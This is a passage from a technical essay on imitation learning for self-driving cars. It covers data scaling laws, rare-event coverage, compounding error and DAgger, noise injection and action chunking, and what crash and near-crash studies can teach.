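In *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021) drop the assumption that the vehicle's state and equations of motion are known exactly. A network estimates the state from camera images, and the designer supplies limits on how wrong the estimate and the equations can be. The barrier condition must then hold with enough margin to cover the worst errors within those limits. The theory also assumes that each measurement corresponds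 to only one state, an assumption that would fail if a parked van hid a pedestrian.

The method was tested in the CARLA simulator on a car that had to stay in its lane. The state had four coordinates: the speed, an internal variable of the speed controller, the sideways distance from the intended path and the error in heading. The learned function controlled only the steering. An automatic controller with full knowledge of the state served as the expert, and the training data came from a left turn on one course. The program relabelled recorded states at the edge of the data as unsafe. With the chosen threshold, these made up 40 per cent of the safe recorded states.

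When the car received its exact state, one run on a second course, which had supplied no training data, ended in a collision. A car that starts inside a properly certified set cannot crash, so either this one started outside the set or some condition of the theorem did not hold. Lindemann and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to satisfy every condition in practice. When the car used a camera to estimate its sideways position, its path deviated further from the expert's. It still received its speed and heading error directly, so the test was much easier than driving from images alone.

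### What it costs to cover the state space

The proofs need a recorded state within $\varepsilon$ of every state in the covered region. For a region of width $r$ in $d$ dimensions, that takes on the order of $(r/\varepsilon)^d$ samples. At ten grid points per dimension, three dimensions need a thousand samples and ten dimensions need ten billion. A car that records its state ten times a second could collect a thousand samples in 100 seconds, but ten billion would take about 32 years of continuous driving, even if no two samples fell in the same grid cell. Halving the spacing in ten dimensions multiplies the number of samples needed by 1,024.

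The earlier example of six vehicles with four coordinates each would need $10^{24}$ samples at ten points per dimension. Robey and colleagues call the exponential growth undesirable, but say that expert demonstrations concentrate on a small part of the state space. Covering only that part takes fewer samples, but the proof then certifies a smaller region.

Driving has structure, so a model with suitable built-in assumptions does not need data from every situation. Part of this structure comes from the choice of coordinates. Lindemann and colleagues described the car's position relative to the path it was following rather than on a map, so a left turn in one town provides data for similar left turns elsewhere.

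A model can generalise further if it uses physics. To avoid hitting a lorry moving at a steady speed, a car must brake at $v^2/(2g)$, where $v$ is the closing speed and $g$ is the gap. A gap of 7.5 metres at a closing speed of 10 m/s requires 6.7 m/s², and so does a gap of 30 metres at 20 m/s. A model that represents both states by the braking they require can learn about one from the other, and ten samples along that single scale cover as much as a hundred on a grid of gaps and speeds.

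Many vehicles in a scene also have little effect on one another. If a policy could consider each of the six separately, it would need six grids of 10,000 points, or 60,000 samples instead of $10^{24}$. This saving disappears when the right action depends on how the objects combine. Phil Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, gives the example of a person, a pole and a stop sign. If the person is resting a hand on a fixed signpost, a car should stop, let them cross if they want to, and go. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign. Any good training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but it may not contain enough examples of both arrangements for a policy to learn the difference.

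Built-in assumptions also weaken the guarantee. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a large neural network is intractable in general, and simple upper bounds can be far too high. Structure therefore makes it plausible that a network generalises well, but developers have to test whether it does.

### What happens as the data grow

Researchers who study this fit a curve to a model's error at several amounts of data. The usual form is

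$$E(x)=E_\infty+\beta x^{-c}$$

where $x$ is the amount of data, $c$ is how quickly extra data reduce the error, and $E_\infty$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained camera-based networks at NVIDIA on between 16 and 8,192 hours of human driving from more than ten countries. The networks predicted the car's path over the next three seconds. To keep the comparison fair, the test roads were in different places from the training roads.

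Measured open loop, as the distance between the predicted and actual end points, the error fell steadily to 0.912 metres at 8,192 hours. The last doubling of the data had reduced it by 2.6 per cent. With the largest error set to 1, the fitted curve was

$$E(x)=0.543+1.358\,x^{-0.396}$$

Naumann and colleagues calculated that another 1 per cent improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, 3 per cent about 29,000 and 5 per cent about 273,000. The curve's limit is only about 7 per cent below its value at 8,192 hours. Even these figures may be optimistic, because a curve fitted to the data up to 2,048 hours had predicted that the model would reach 0.912 metres with 4,793 hours, which was too few.

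The limit depends partly on the size of the network. A larger network reached the same accuracy with about 3,000 hours, 63 per cent less data. The amount of useful data also depends on the manoeuvre. Lane keeping made up 91.8 per cent of the recordings, turns 5.2 per cent and lane changes 3 per cent. At 8,192 hours, the smaller network's error was 0.88 metres in lane keeping, 1.54 in lane changes and 1.73 in turns. Turns and lane changes are inherently harder to predict, so their rarity may not explain the whole difference.

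In closed loop, the gains stopped much earlier. Naumann and colleagues tested the networks in a photorealistic simulator on two motorway routes with little traffic and measured how far the car drove before leaving the road. The distance increased up to 256 hours of training data, then levelled off at around a kilometre. Varying the training images did not help, nor did enlarging the part of the network that plans the path. They attribute the plateau partly to the car drifting into states that the recordings lack, a problem that more recordings of the same kind would not fix. Differences between real and simulated images may also have contributed.

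Waymo's study had a more encouraging result. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles. Their networks received maps, traffic-light states and the tracked positions of road users in place of camera images, and predicted the movements of up to eight road users over 11 seconds. The team trained 84 networks with between 0.9 and 118 million adjustable weights, and found the best combination of network size and data for each budget of computation $C$:

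$$\text{weights}\propto C^{0.63},\qquad \text{training examples}\propto C^{0.44}$$

With ten times the computation, the best network is about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same amount of computation, the best driving network was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, so it needed more data for its size. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this is partly because most of the recordings show uninteresting behaviour, such as driving straight.

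The prediction error fell as computation grew, along a curve of the same form as NVIDIA's, which again levelled off toward a constant error. Baniodeh and colleagues do not know whether this constant reflects real unpredictability in traffic or the limits of their data and inputs. They also adapted the networks to drive a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time, among vehicles that either replayed recordings or reacted to the car. The number of failures also fell as computation grew. They caution that their experiments span too small a range to establish a law.

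The closed-loop results disagree partly because Waymo's networks did not have to interpret simulated images, and because they chose each action from 128 candidate paths, whereas NVIDIA's produced one. The failure counts also measure different things. Waymo counted a run as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver, so a fall in total failures doesn't show how much collisions fell. Because the networks and the data grew together, the result also can't show the effect of more data alone.

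The content of the data matters as well as the amount. Zheng and colleagues found that adding rare scenarios helped more than adding randomly chosen ones, according to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), which examines how prediction and planning improve with data. Baniodeh and colleagues report that the work used 30,000 hours of driving in 23 kinds of scenario and found gains in both open and closed loop.

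We can learn very little about rare cases from a model's average error, even when that error falls smoothly. Suppose one training example in a million shows a rare event, and the model's error on it is 100 times the average. The event then accounts for 0.01 per cent of the total error, so learning to handle it perfectly would lower the average by only that much, a hundredth of the smallest improvement that Naumann and colleagues projected.

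### The curse of rarity

Events critical to safety are hard to learn because they are so rare that most driving data carry almost no information about them. Liu and Feng call this the *curse of rarity*. Baniodeh and colleagues trained a network on batches of 512 examples, adjusting it after each batch. An event that occurs once in a million examples would appear in about one batch in 1,950. All the other adjustments would fit the network to more common situations, and some might undo what it had learned about the rare event.

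Measuring rare events is also slow. An estimate of an event's frequency from $n$ occurrences has a typical relative error of about $1/\sqrt n$, so it takes 100 occurrences to get within roughly 10 per cent. Koopman compares the chance of dying in a car crash during one mile of driving to the chance of winning the American Powerball jackpot with three tickets. Each ticket has a 1 in 292,201,338 chance of winning, so the comparison implies about one death per 97 million miles. Observing 100 deaths would take about 9.7 billion miles, or almost 27 years for a fleet driving a million miles a day. A dataset of 5.6 million miles, the size of Waymo's, would have about a 6 per cent chance of containing even one death.

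A fatal crash isn't an example to imitate, so a record of a driver who coped with the same situation would be more useful. Such records may be far more common, but crash statistics don't count them. Developers can also search for rare situations, as Waymo did in building *WOD-E2E*. This makes training more efficient but doesn't make the situations occur more often.

### Does the tail run out?

Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues that driving has a *long tail* of many different events that are each so rare that they are probably missing from the training data, but together are common enough to matter. He counts anything under-represented in the training data as an edge case, even if it is ordinary elsewhere. Someone wearing a heavy parka in summer would be an edge case. A damp road would also be one if the model had trained only on dry and wet roads,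 so gaps in the data can lie between familiar conditions as well as beyond them.

How much additional data would help depends on how often each type of rare event occurs. In both of the hypothetical cases below, a car meets a rare event every 100,000 miles on average, and recording one event of a type is enough to learn it. In the simpler case, there are 1,000 types, each of which occurs once in 100 million miles. In the other, a third of the events belong to types that occur once in 100 million miles, a third to types that occur once in a billion and a third to types that occur once in 10 billion, which makes about 37,000 types. The table gives the average distance a car would then drive before meeting a type that is not yet in the data.

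| Miles recorded | All types equally rare | Three levels of rarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 100 million | 270,000 | 130,000 |
| 1 billion | 2.2 billion | 240,000 |
| 10 billion | Practically unlimited | 820,000 |

If all types are equally rare, a billion miles of driving covers practically all of them. With three levels of rarity, increasing the mileage a hundredfold from 100 million makes new types only about six times less frequent. Real driving could have more levels, and Koopman adds that the world keeps changing, so new types appear while developers are collecting the old ones. He also doubts that one example of a type is enough, since retraining on a known problem doesn't always fix it. He does not expect the industry to solve this training problem in the foreseeable future.

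Those who expect scale to close the gap can answer that the table counts each type as something to be learned separately. If slowing down and leaving more room works for thousands of types, a policy that has learned to do this doesn't need to see every one. Larger networks also learn more from the same recordings, as NVIDIA's results show, and developers can use more than their own cars' driving. When Baniodeh and colleagues left the Waymo car's own path out of the training data, the networks still learned to predict it from the behaviour of other road users. Ten miles of observing others helped about as much as two or three miles of demonstrations, although Waymo's own cars had recorded all of those observations.

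Koopman agrees that people cope with new situations partly by noticing that something is wrong and reducing their risk while they work out what to do. But he objects that machine learning tends to be overconfident in those situations. A general habit of caution helps only if the policy detects when to apply it.

A car can be safe enough even if it keeps meeting new types of situation. Koopman writes that the question is whether developers can catch enough edge cases to make the remaining risk acceptable. In the example with three levels, a car trained on a billion miles still meets a new type every 240,000 miles. If one in 1,000 of these encounters were fatal, new types would cause a death every 240 million miles, well below the human rate. If one in 100 were fatal, they would cause a death every 24 million miles, about four times the human rate. The scaling studies measure neither how often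 new types appear nor how badly a policy handles them. Developers could provide better evidence by publishing both figures at several fleet sizes.

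## Why does a learned driver drift out of the states it was trained on?

Other road users can put the car in states that the recordings lack, and so can the policy, whenever a small error in steering or braking takes the car somewhere the human driver didn't go. *Covariate shift* is the difference between the states in the training data and the states the policy meets when it drives. *Compounding error* is the growth of small mistakes as each one leads to states that the training data cover less well. How fast mistakes can grow depends largely on whether the demonstrations include any corrections.

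### An early network that had to learn to return to its lane

*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) presented a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van along a 400-metre path through the Carnegie Mellon campus at half a metre per second. The network received a coarse camera image and a laser range image, and chose among 45 steering curvatures. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 artificial pictures of roads, seen from many positions and angles. The correct answer for each picture was the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road 7 metres ahead. For a van pointing along a straight road but 1 metre to the side of the centre, that curve has a radius of 25 metres, so the training data already included examples of how to recover.

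Pomerleau wanted to train on real driving instead, but warned that the network would also need examples of returning to the road centre after a mistake. He explained why two years later, in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. A person steers down the middle of the road, so the training images never show a misaligned van, but the network will occasionally stray when it drives. His software shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, in which the van appeared up to 1.25 metres to one side and turned by up to 6 degrees. For each new image, it changed the driver's steering direction to one that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been aiming for. After about five minutes of training on a person's driving, the network could steer the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour.

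The altered images addressed off-course states, but ALVINN needed a separate remedy for unfamiliar scenes such as traffic. A typical four-minute training run contained few or no passing cars, and Pomerleau (1992), in *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, reports that such rare situations could make the steering erratic. He added modelled examples of them to the training data. A network trained on two miles of highway then drove 21.2 miles at up to 55 miles per hour.

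### How a small error rate can become a large cost

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the damage that covariate shift can do. Suppose a drive has $T$ steps, each step receives a penalty between 0 and 1, and the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's in a state drawn from the expert's drives.

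Until its first mistake, the policy does what the expert would do and visits the same states. If $\varepsilon_t$ is its error rate at step $t$ of the expert's drives, the chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that the policy may be in states about which $\varepsilon$ gives no information, so the proof assumes the worst, a cost of 1 at every remaining step. If $J$ is the expected total cost of a drive, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi^*$ the expert, then

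$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\ \le\ T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\ =\ T^2\varepsilon$$

The last step holds because the $\varepsilon_t$ average to $\varepsilon$.

At ten decisions a second, a minute of driving has 600 steps. With an error rate of 0.001, a policy whose mistakes had no effect on later states would make an average of $\varepsilon T=0.6$ mistakes a minute. The upper bound on the extra cost is $\varepsilon T^2=360$, out of a possible 600. A policy can reach this bound if it makes all its errors at the first step, where it is wrong in 60 per cent of drives, and never recovers. Its average error rate is still 0.001, but it loses all 600 steps in 60 per cent of drives, an average of 360 steps per drive. If mistakes are instead independent and equally likely at every step, and every step from the first mistake onward is lost, the expected loss is about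 149 steps.

The bound is an upper limit, so a policy with an error rate of 0.001 won't necessarily fail. It is high because the proof allows for a policy that never recovers from its first mistake. A policy that has learned from bends in the road how to steer back to the centre may add very little cost. The cost can also measure something as mild as disagreement with the expert, rather than a crash. At this error rate, $T^2\varepsilon$ exceeds the maximum possible cost for drives of more than 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds, so the bound no longer rules anything out.

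Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, observed this effect in a simple controller they trained to steer a kart in a video game, on a track that floats in space. Training it on more laps by a human expert did not improve it, because the laps were nearly alike and did not show how to recover. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) reports that the cloned controller fell off three or four times a lap. It made few errors on expert laps held back from training, so the falls were not caused by too little data or too simple a model.

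Ross and colleagues saw the same thing in *Super Mario Bros.*, where the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned player often ended up pressed against an obstacle and stayed there, because it had no examples of jumping from that position. Naumann and colleagues offered a similar explanation for the plateau in their closed-loop tests.

### DAgger: labelling the learner's own states

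Bagnell draws the lesson that "one cannot learn to drive a car simply by watching someone else do it". Ross and Bagnell first proposed training a separate policy for each step, using the states to which the policies for the earlier steps lead. A minute of driving would then need 600 policies, trained one after another. Ross and colleagues replaced this with a more practical method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

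1. An expert drives, and the developer trains a first policy on the recorded states and actions.
2. The policy drives, so that its own errors determine which states it visits. The expert may take some of the decisions in the early rounds.
3. For every state visited, the expert gives the action that he or she would have taken. The car does not carry it out.
4. The developer adds these states and actions to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
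5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for $N$ rounds, the developer keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

If a policy steers too close to the edge of the road, the training data for the next round includes the expert's correction for that position. In the kart game, with one lap of data per round, the policy almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never did after 15.

The guarantee uses $\varepsilon_N$, the lowest average error that any single policy of the chosen type could achieve on the states from all $N$ rounds. If the number of rounds is roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the trained policies satisfies

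$$J(\pi)\ \le\ J(\pi^*)+u\,T\,\varepsilon_N+O(1)$$

where $u$ measures how costly one mistake is to repair and $O(1)$ is a term that does not grow with the length of the drive. With $u=1$ and $\varepsilon_N=0.001$, the part that grows with $T$ comes to 0.6 over 600 steps, compared with 360 for behaviour cloning.

However, the two error rates may differ. A learner's drives contain more varied states than an expert's, and a small model may be unable to fit them all, which would raise $\varepsilon_N$. The proof also assumes unlimited driving in each round and a training loss that is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction from a single minimum. Simple linear controllers can meet the second condition, but deep networks generally don't. With a limited number of drives per round, the number of rounds in the proof grows with the square of $uT$, far more than the 15 the kart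 needed. Bagnell reports that the method often works well even where the theory doesn't strictly apply.

Human drivers find step 3 difficult. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues point out in *HG-DAgger* that people steer by feeling how the car responds, which they can't do without control of it. If control switches back and forth between the human and the policy, the car seems to lag and the driver may overcorrect. Letting a half-trained policy drive a real car is also dangerous. In their version, the policy drives until a human judges the state unsafe, takes over and brings the car back. They add only the human's actions during these recoveries to the training data.

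Kelly and colleagues tested their human-controlled version of DAgger on a two-lane road where the car had to weave between stationary cars about 30 metres apart. All the policies started from 10,000 recorded expert actions, followed by five rounds of up to 2,000 more. The human-controlled version learned from fewer examples than ordinary DAgger or behaviour cloning and drove more like a person. Kelly and colleagues also trained and tested policies on a real car, with simulated obstacles and a safety driver. They caution that the method is unsuitable where people can't recognise danger and react quickly enough. Takeover records have the same limit, because a human who intervenes too late leaves no successful recovery to copy.

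### What one mistake costs to repair

The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. If $Q^*(s,a)$ is the cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then letting the expert finish, the definition is

$$Q^*(s,a)-Q^*(s,\pi^*(s))\ \le\ u$$

for every action and every state that the policy reaches. To prove the bound, Ross and colleagues compare drives in which the policy controls the first $k$ steps and the expert controls the rest. With $k=0$ the expert drives the whole way, and with $k=T$ the policy does. Raising $k$ by one gives the policy one more decision. That changes the cost only if the policy disagrees with the expert, and then by at most $u$. Adding up all $T$ changes gives $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate on the policy's own states.

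If the expert can recover from any mistake with at most 20 steps' worth of extra cost, $u$ is 20 and the total extra cost over 600 steps is at most $20\times0.6=12$. If one mistake can ruin the whole drive, $u$ is 600 and the bound is 360 again, so DAgger has no better guarantee than behaviour cloning.

The braking example shows how $u$ depends on the state. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s and should be braking, but the policy does nothing for a tenth of a second and the car travels 2 metres. If the obstacle was 50 metres away, the braking needed to stop in time rises from 4 to about 4.2 m/s², which the expert can easily supply. If it was 25 metres away, the car will hit it at 5.7 m/s even if the expert then brakes fully. The guarantee uses the largest $u$ in any state that the policy reaches, so it weakens sharply if the policy ever drives near the edge of the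 viability kernel.

Such a policy could still be safe if it is very reliable near the edge, because the actual extra cost in the proof is a sum that weights each mistake by how often it occurs and how much it costs. But DAgger's training treats all disagreements with the expert alike, whether they cause a crash or a slightly late lane change. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) extended the approach to use the cost of each action as well. Bagnell describes that cost as roughly how hard it would be for the teacher to recover from the learner's mistake, and notes that estimating it may take much more data and computation.

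### Braking because the car was already braking

A policy can drift especially quickly if its inputs reveal its last action. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car approaching a yellow light. The human driver decides whether to brake based on the timing of the light and any pedestrians. But in the recordings, the driver's previous action predicts the current one almost every time.

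Suppose a driver presses or releases the brake six times in a minute. At ten decisions a second, the rule "do whatever you did last time" is right at about 594 of the 600 steps, or 99 per cent. It would score well on recorded drives the network had never seen, yet a car that followed it would never start braking on its own. If the car did brake by mistake, it would keep braking, because the rule repeats the last command. Spencer and colleagues cite several driving projects that met this latching effect.

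ALVINN had a similar weakness. An early version took as input whether the road had looked lighter than its surroundings in the previous image, and had to output the same judgement for the current one. The answer rarely changes between images, so the network could have learned to copy its input. To prevent this, Pomerleau set that input to random values early in training. A later network learned to drive on a poorly defined dirt road by relying on a ditch along the right side. When the van drove the other way, the ditch was on its left, and it swerved from side to side.

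De Haan and colleagues had earlier explained such failures as causal mistakes, in which the network treats something that accompanies the expert's decision as its cause. Spencer and colleagues reply that in the cases studied, the network could observe everything relevant. Behaviour cloning would therefore recover the right rule, given unlimited data covering every state and a model able to represent the expert. For this reason they treat latching as covariate shift, made worse by limited data or too restricted a model. They accept that if the expert reacted to something the network could not observe, even unlimited data would leave a problem. Removing past actions from the inputs is not a complete remedy, since a policy often needs them to drive smoothly.

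If latching is covariate shift, how badly cloning fails depends on which states the expert visits. Let $C$ be the largest factor by which the policy visits any state more often than the expert does. Spencer and colleagues show that the extra cost of cloning is at most

$$\min\left(T\,C\,u\,\varepsilon,\ T^2\varepsilon\right)$$

With $T=600$, $\varepsilon=0.001$, $u=20$ and $C=10$, this is 120, a third of the earlier ceiling. At $C=30$ there is no improvement. They argue that as long as $C$ is finite, a developer can do better without further help from the expert, by running the policy in a simulator to see which states it visits and then adjusting the training on the existing demonstrations to match.

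If the expert never enters a state that the policy reaches, $C$ is infinite, and Spencer and colleagues conclude that a policy that cannot copy the expert perfectly needs more help from the expert. The phone user's position just behind the lorry comes close to this case, because careful drivers are hardly ever there. Spencer and colleagues also found that cloning worked very well on the standard imitation learning tests, and argued that those tests were too easy to expose the problem. Good results on those tests are therefore weak evidence about driving.

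### Discrete choices and continuous controls

More recent theoretical results for behaviour cloning are mixed. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, report that Foster and colleagues (2024) removed the harmful effect of a task's length in some situations by using the log loss, which penalises a policy more when it gave the expert's action a lower probability. The conditions for this result suit discrete actions, such as the next word in a sentence or the next move in chess.

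A simple version of the argument counts whole drives instead of steps. Suppose a candidate policy would disagree with the expert at least once in 5 per cent of drives. The chance that it matches every action in 200 recorded drives is $0.95^{200}$, or about 1 in 28,500. A policy that passes this test is therefore unlikely to disagree in more than a small share of new drives, whether a drive lasts a minute or an hour. The number of recorded drives the developer needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies.

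Ross and Bagnell's argument counts a policy as wrong whenever its action differs from the expert's. A policy can match the choice between "brake" and "don't brake" exactly, but it can't match a steering angle to every decimal place. It would therefore be wrong at nearly every step, and $\varepsilon$ would be close to 1, even if the car followed the expert's path to within a centimetre. For continuous actions, it matters more whether small errors shrink or grow. If a sideways error shrinks by 10 per cent at each step while the policy adds a new error of 1 centimetre, the total never exceeds 10 centimetres. If the error grows by 10 per cent at each step, a single error of 1 millimetre reaches about 30 centimetres in 60 steps.

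Simchowitz and colleagues prove that such exponential growth can occur even in apparently harmless systems. Their first result concerns *stable* systems, where the effect of a disturbance fades exponentially, both when nobody controls the system and when the expert does. The expert is also smooth, meaning that it takes similar actions in similar states. They construct a family of such problems in which any equally smooth learned policy, however it was trained, can make errors in use that are exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than the error achievable on the expert's own states. This remains true if the policy adds randomness that does not depend on the state. If the system may be unstable without control, the growth is unavoidable for every kind of policy and every method that learns only from the expert's recordings.

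The proof relies on two systems that the learner cannot tell apart. A one-coordinate example shows how this works in the unstable case. Let $x$ be a vehicle's sideways distance from its intended path and $a$ its steering command, with

$$x_{t+1}=1.1\,x_t+b\,a_t$$

where $b$ is 1 in one system and $-1$ in the other. Turning the wheel thus moves the two vehicles in opposite directions, rather as a trailer swings the opposite way in reverse. In either system the expert stays on the path, so every record shows $x=0$ and $a=0$, and the records are identical.

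The learner responds to an error $x$ with the action $a=kx$, and must choose $k$ without knowing $b$. Errors shrink only if $k$ is between $-2.1$ and $-0.1$ when $b=1$, and between 0.1 and 2.1 when $b=-1$. No $k$ satisfies both conditions, so any choice lets a small error grow exponentially in at least one of the two systems.

If the factor 1.1 were 0.9, the learner could avoid the problem by doing nothing, since errors would then shrink in both systems. Simchowitz and colleagues rule this out with a stable two-coordinate example in which the demonstrations require the policy to act. A policy that does nothing imitates the demonstrations poorly, and one that imitates them well makes one of the two systems unstable. In their simulations of such a system, the errors of an ordinary cloned policy built up over time. Sending no commands, or random ones, gave larger errors at first, but these did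 not build up and ended up smaller than those of every learned policy.

The result depends on the learner not knowing $b$. If the learner knows the equations of motion, some procedures avoid the exponential growth, although they may take an impractical amount of computation. Engineers have such equations for the car, but not for other drivers. If the car edges into a gap, the driver behind may slow down or speed up, and recordings in which no human edged into a gap don't show which. That ambiguity resembles the two-systems example, but nobody has shown that ordinary traffic has the structure the proof requires. The theorem shows that such problems exist, but not how common they are in driving.

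Not all policies fail in the stable case. In the same simulations, a diffusion policy, which builds each action by gradually refining random noise, accumulated less error than the ordinary policy. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that even plain behaviour cloning avoids the problem if the expert's states are spread out enough.

### Short action sequences and deliberate noise

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) develop two practical methods from these exceptions in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. Both methods assume a stable expert, meaning one who returns to roughly the same path after being pushed off course.

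*Action chunking* means that the policy predicts a short sequence of actions and the vehicle carries them all out before the policy looks at the state again. This prevents exponential growth if the system is stable without feedback and the sequences are long enough. Suppose two identical vehicles start a small distance apart and receive the same commands. Stability means that the distance between them after $\ell$ steps is at most

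$$C_{\text{stab}}\,\rho^{\ell}$$

times the original distance, where $C_{\text{stab}}$ is at least 1 and $\rho$ is below 1. With $C_{\text{stab}}=5$ and $\rho=0.9$, the distance may grow at first, but after 16 steps it is certain to be smaller than it was at the start. A policy that reacts at every step can keep adding to an error before it has had time to fade. One that waits 16 steps gives the system time to settle.

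A car is not stable in this sense if the policy controls the steering wheel directly. At 25 m/s, a car pointing 1 degree away from its lane drifts 44 centimetres sideways every second until something corrects it. Zhang and colleagues note that a fast low-level controller can make a robot stable if the policy only sets where the robot should go. A driving network that outputs a path for such a controller to follow may therefore meet the stability condition for lane position, but the controller would not by itself keep the right distance from a lorry.

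Waiting is also risky in traffic. At ten decisions a second, a 16-step chunk lasts 1.6 seconds, in which a car at 25 m/s travels 40 metres without responding to anything new. Near-crashes often leave two seconds or less to react, so chunks short enough for traffic might be too short for the guarantee to hold.

Zhang and colleagues' other method, *noise injection*, changes the demonstrations and doesn't require the system to be stable on its own. While the expert controls the vehicle, a program adds small random disturbances to some of the commands. The recording pairs each resulting state with the action the expert intended. In the two-systems example, one small push away from $x=0$ would be enough to tell the systems apart, because the expert would respond with a negative command if $b=1$ and a positive command in the other system.

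Noise injection doesn't require the expert to see what the learned policy does. DAgger reaches the relevant states by letting each new policy make its own mistakes, whereas noise injection produces those states in advance by randomly changing the vehicle's commands. A policy's mistakes also affect the vehicle through its commands, so the random changes push it in the same directions. The demonstrations therefore don't need to cover every possible state. In tests with simulated running robots, enough fixed random noise worked about as well as more elaborate methods that repeatedly consult the expert, and sometimes better.

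Bagnell's remark about learning by watching therefore needs a qualification, because a learner may not need to drive during training if it can watch an expert whose steering is slightly disturbed. Data covering the states near good trajectories can be enough for the errors that a policy makes itself, at least where the expert reliably recovers and the conditions of the theorem hold.

### Disturbances that come from other road users

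Whether local coverage also prepares a policy for other people's mistakes depends on how large the disturbances are. Take a car whose expert driver removes 10 per cent of any sideways error at each step, and add random disturbances with a typical size of 5 centimetres per step. The car's distance from its path will then have a standard deviation of

$$\frac{0.05}{\sqrt{1-0.9^2}}\approx 0.11\ \text{metres}$$

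The recordings will contain many corrections from offsets of 10 or 20 centimetres. A policy that errs by 1 centimetre per step, and corrects its errors as the expert does, stays within 10 centimetres and so remains in states that the recordings cover. If a collision or a sudden swerve moves the car a metre, it is almost nine standard deviations away, and the recordings would contain practically no such states.

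Distance to other vehicles works in the same way. In the opening example, braking slightly too gently left the car 17.5 metres behind the lorry instead of 30. Small random errors would usually change the distance less. But if a van pulls in 10 metres ahead, travelling 10 m/s slower, the car immediately needs to brake at 5 m/s². Small changes to the car's earlier commands could not have put it in that state.

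The theory is of little help with the van. Zhang and colleagues compare a policy with the expert from the same distribution of starting states, in a system where the same action in the same state always has the same result. The comparison therefore covers surprises by other drivers only if the model's starting conditions include them, and then only as often as they occur there. The stability condition is also too strong for driving as a whole. Its basic form requires the expert to recover from any starting state, which no driver can do once a collision is inevitable. Zhang and colleagues say that versions limited to a region are possible, but in traffic that region could not extend beyond the viability kernel.

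Ordinary recordings cover many disturbances caused by other drivers. A careful driver seldom drifts too close to a lorry but often has to react when someone else cuts in, and a policy can copy those reactions. Severe cases are rare, so the recordings contain few examples to learn from, a problem known as the curse of rarity.

A policy's own errors can also leave it less room to respond to other drivers' errors. Suppose the lorry and the car behind it are both travelling at 15 m/s when the lorry brakes as hard as it can, and the car brakes equally hard one second later. The delay uses up 15 metres of the gap between them. The human driver, following at 30 metres, stops with 15 metres to spare, while the learned policy, following at 17.5 metres, stops with only 2.5. Recordings of drivers who keep a 30-metre gap show how they respond to a braking lorry from that distance, but not how they would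 respond from 17.5 metres. Noise injection could supply the missing examples if the disturbances were large enough to shorten the following distance, but the demonstrator would then have to drive with less room for error.

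## Can near-crashes, crashes and synthetic errors teach recovery?

Asking people to drive with less room for error is risky, so developers have looked for examples of recovery elsewhere. One source is instrumented cars, which sometimes record ordinary drivers in emergencies. Developers can also alter a recording of safe driving so that the car appears to have made a mistake, then work out the right correction. Both approaches add dangerous states to the training data, but these states help only if they are paired with good actions.

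### What the driving studies hold

Most of the 1,549 crashes that analysts confirmed in the SHRP 2 study were trivial. Hankey and colleagues classed 637 as low-risk tyre strikes and 633 as other contacts or road departures with little or no damage. They judged that 271 were probably serious enough to report to the police. *Steering or braking avoidance response in SHRP2 rear-end crashes and near-crashes* (Sarkar, Hickman and colleagues, 2021) reports that participants drove nearly 40 million miles. That is about 150,000 miles for each of the 271 more serious crashes.

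Another account of the same study, *Second strategic highway research program naturalistic driving study methods*, gives higher totals of more than 1,900 crashes and 6,900 near-crashes. Hankey and colleagues had expected their project to miss far more near-crashes than crashes, because it concentrated on finding crashes. *Two Years of Human Truck Driving Performance Data*, from FMCSA, the American regulator of commercial vehicles, covers 3,781 lorry crashes in 3.44 billion miles.

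Analysts define and find these events in ways that favour last-moment responses. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, defines a near-crash as an event that requires a rapid manoeuvre approaching the limits of the vehicle. The SHRP 2 analysts also found milder conflicts, in which a driver had to act to avoid a crash but had more time. Their hard-braking filter correctly flagged milder conflicts 4,680 times and near-crashes 3,950 times, but they did not code the milder conflicts for further study. A driving policy might learn more from these, because they show drivers correcting a problem while gentle braking is still enough. Some near-crashes show no recovery by the recorded driver, since the definition includes cases where another driver, a cyclist or a pedestrian gets out of the way.

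### What one response can show

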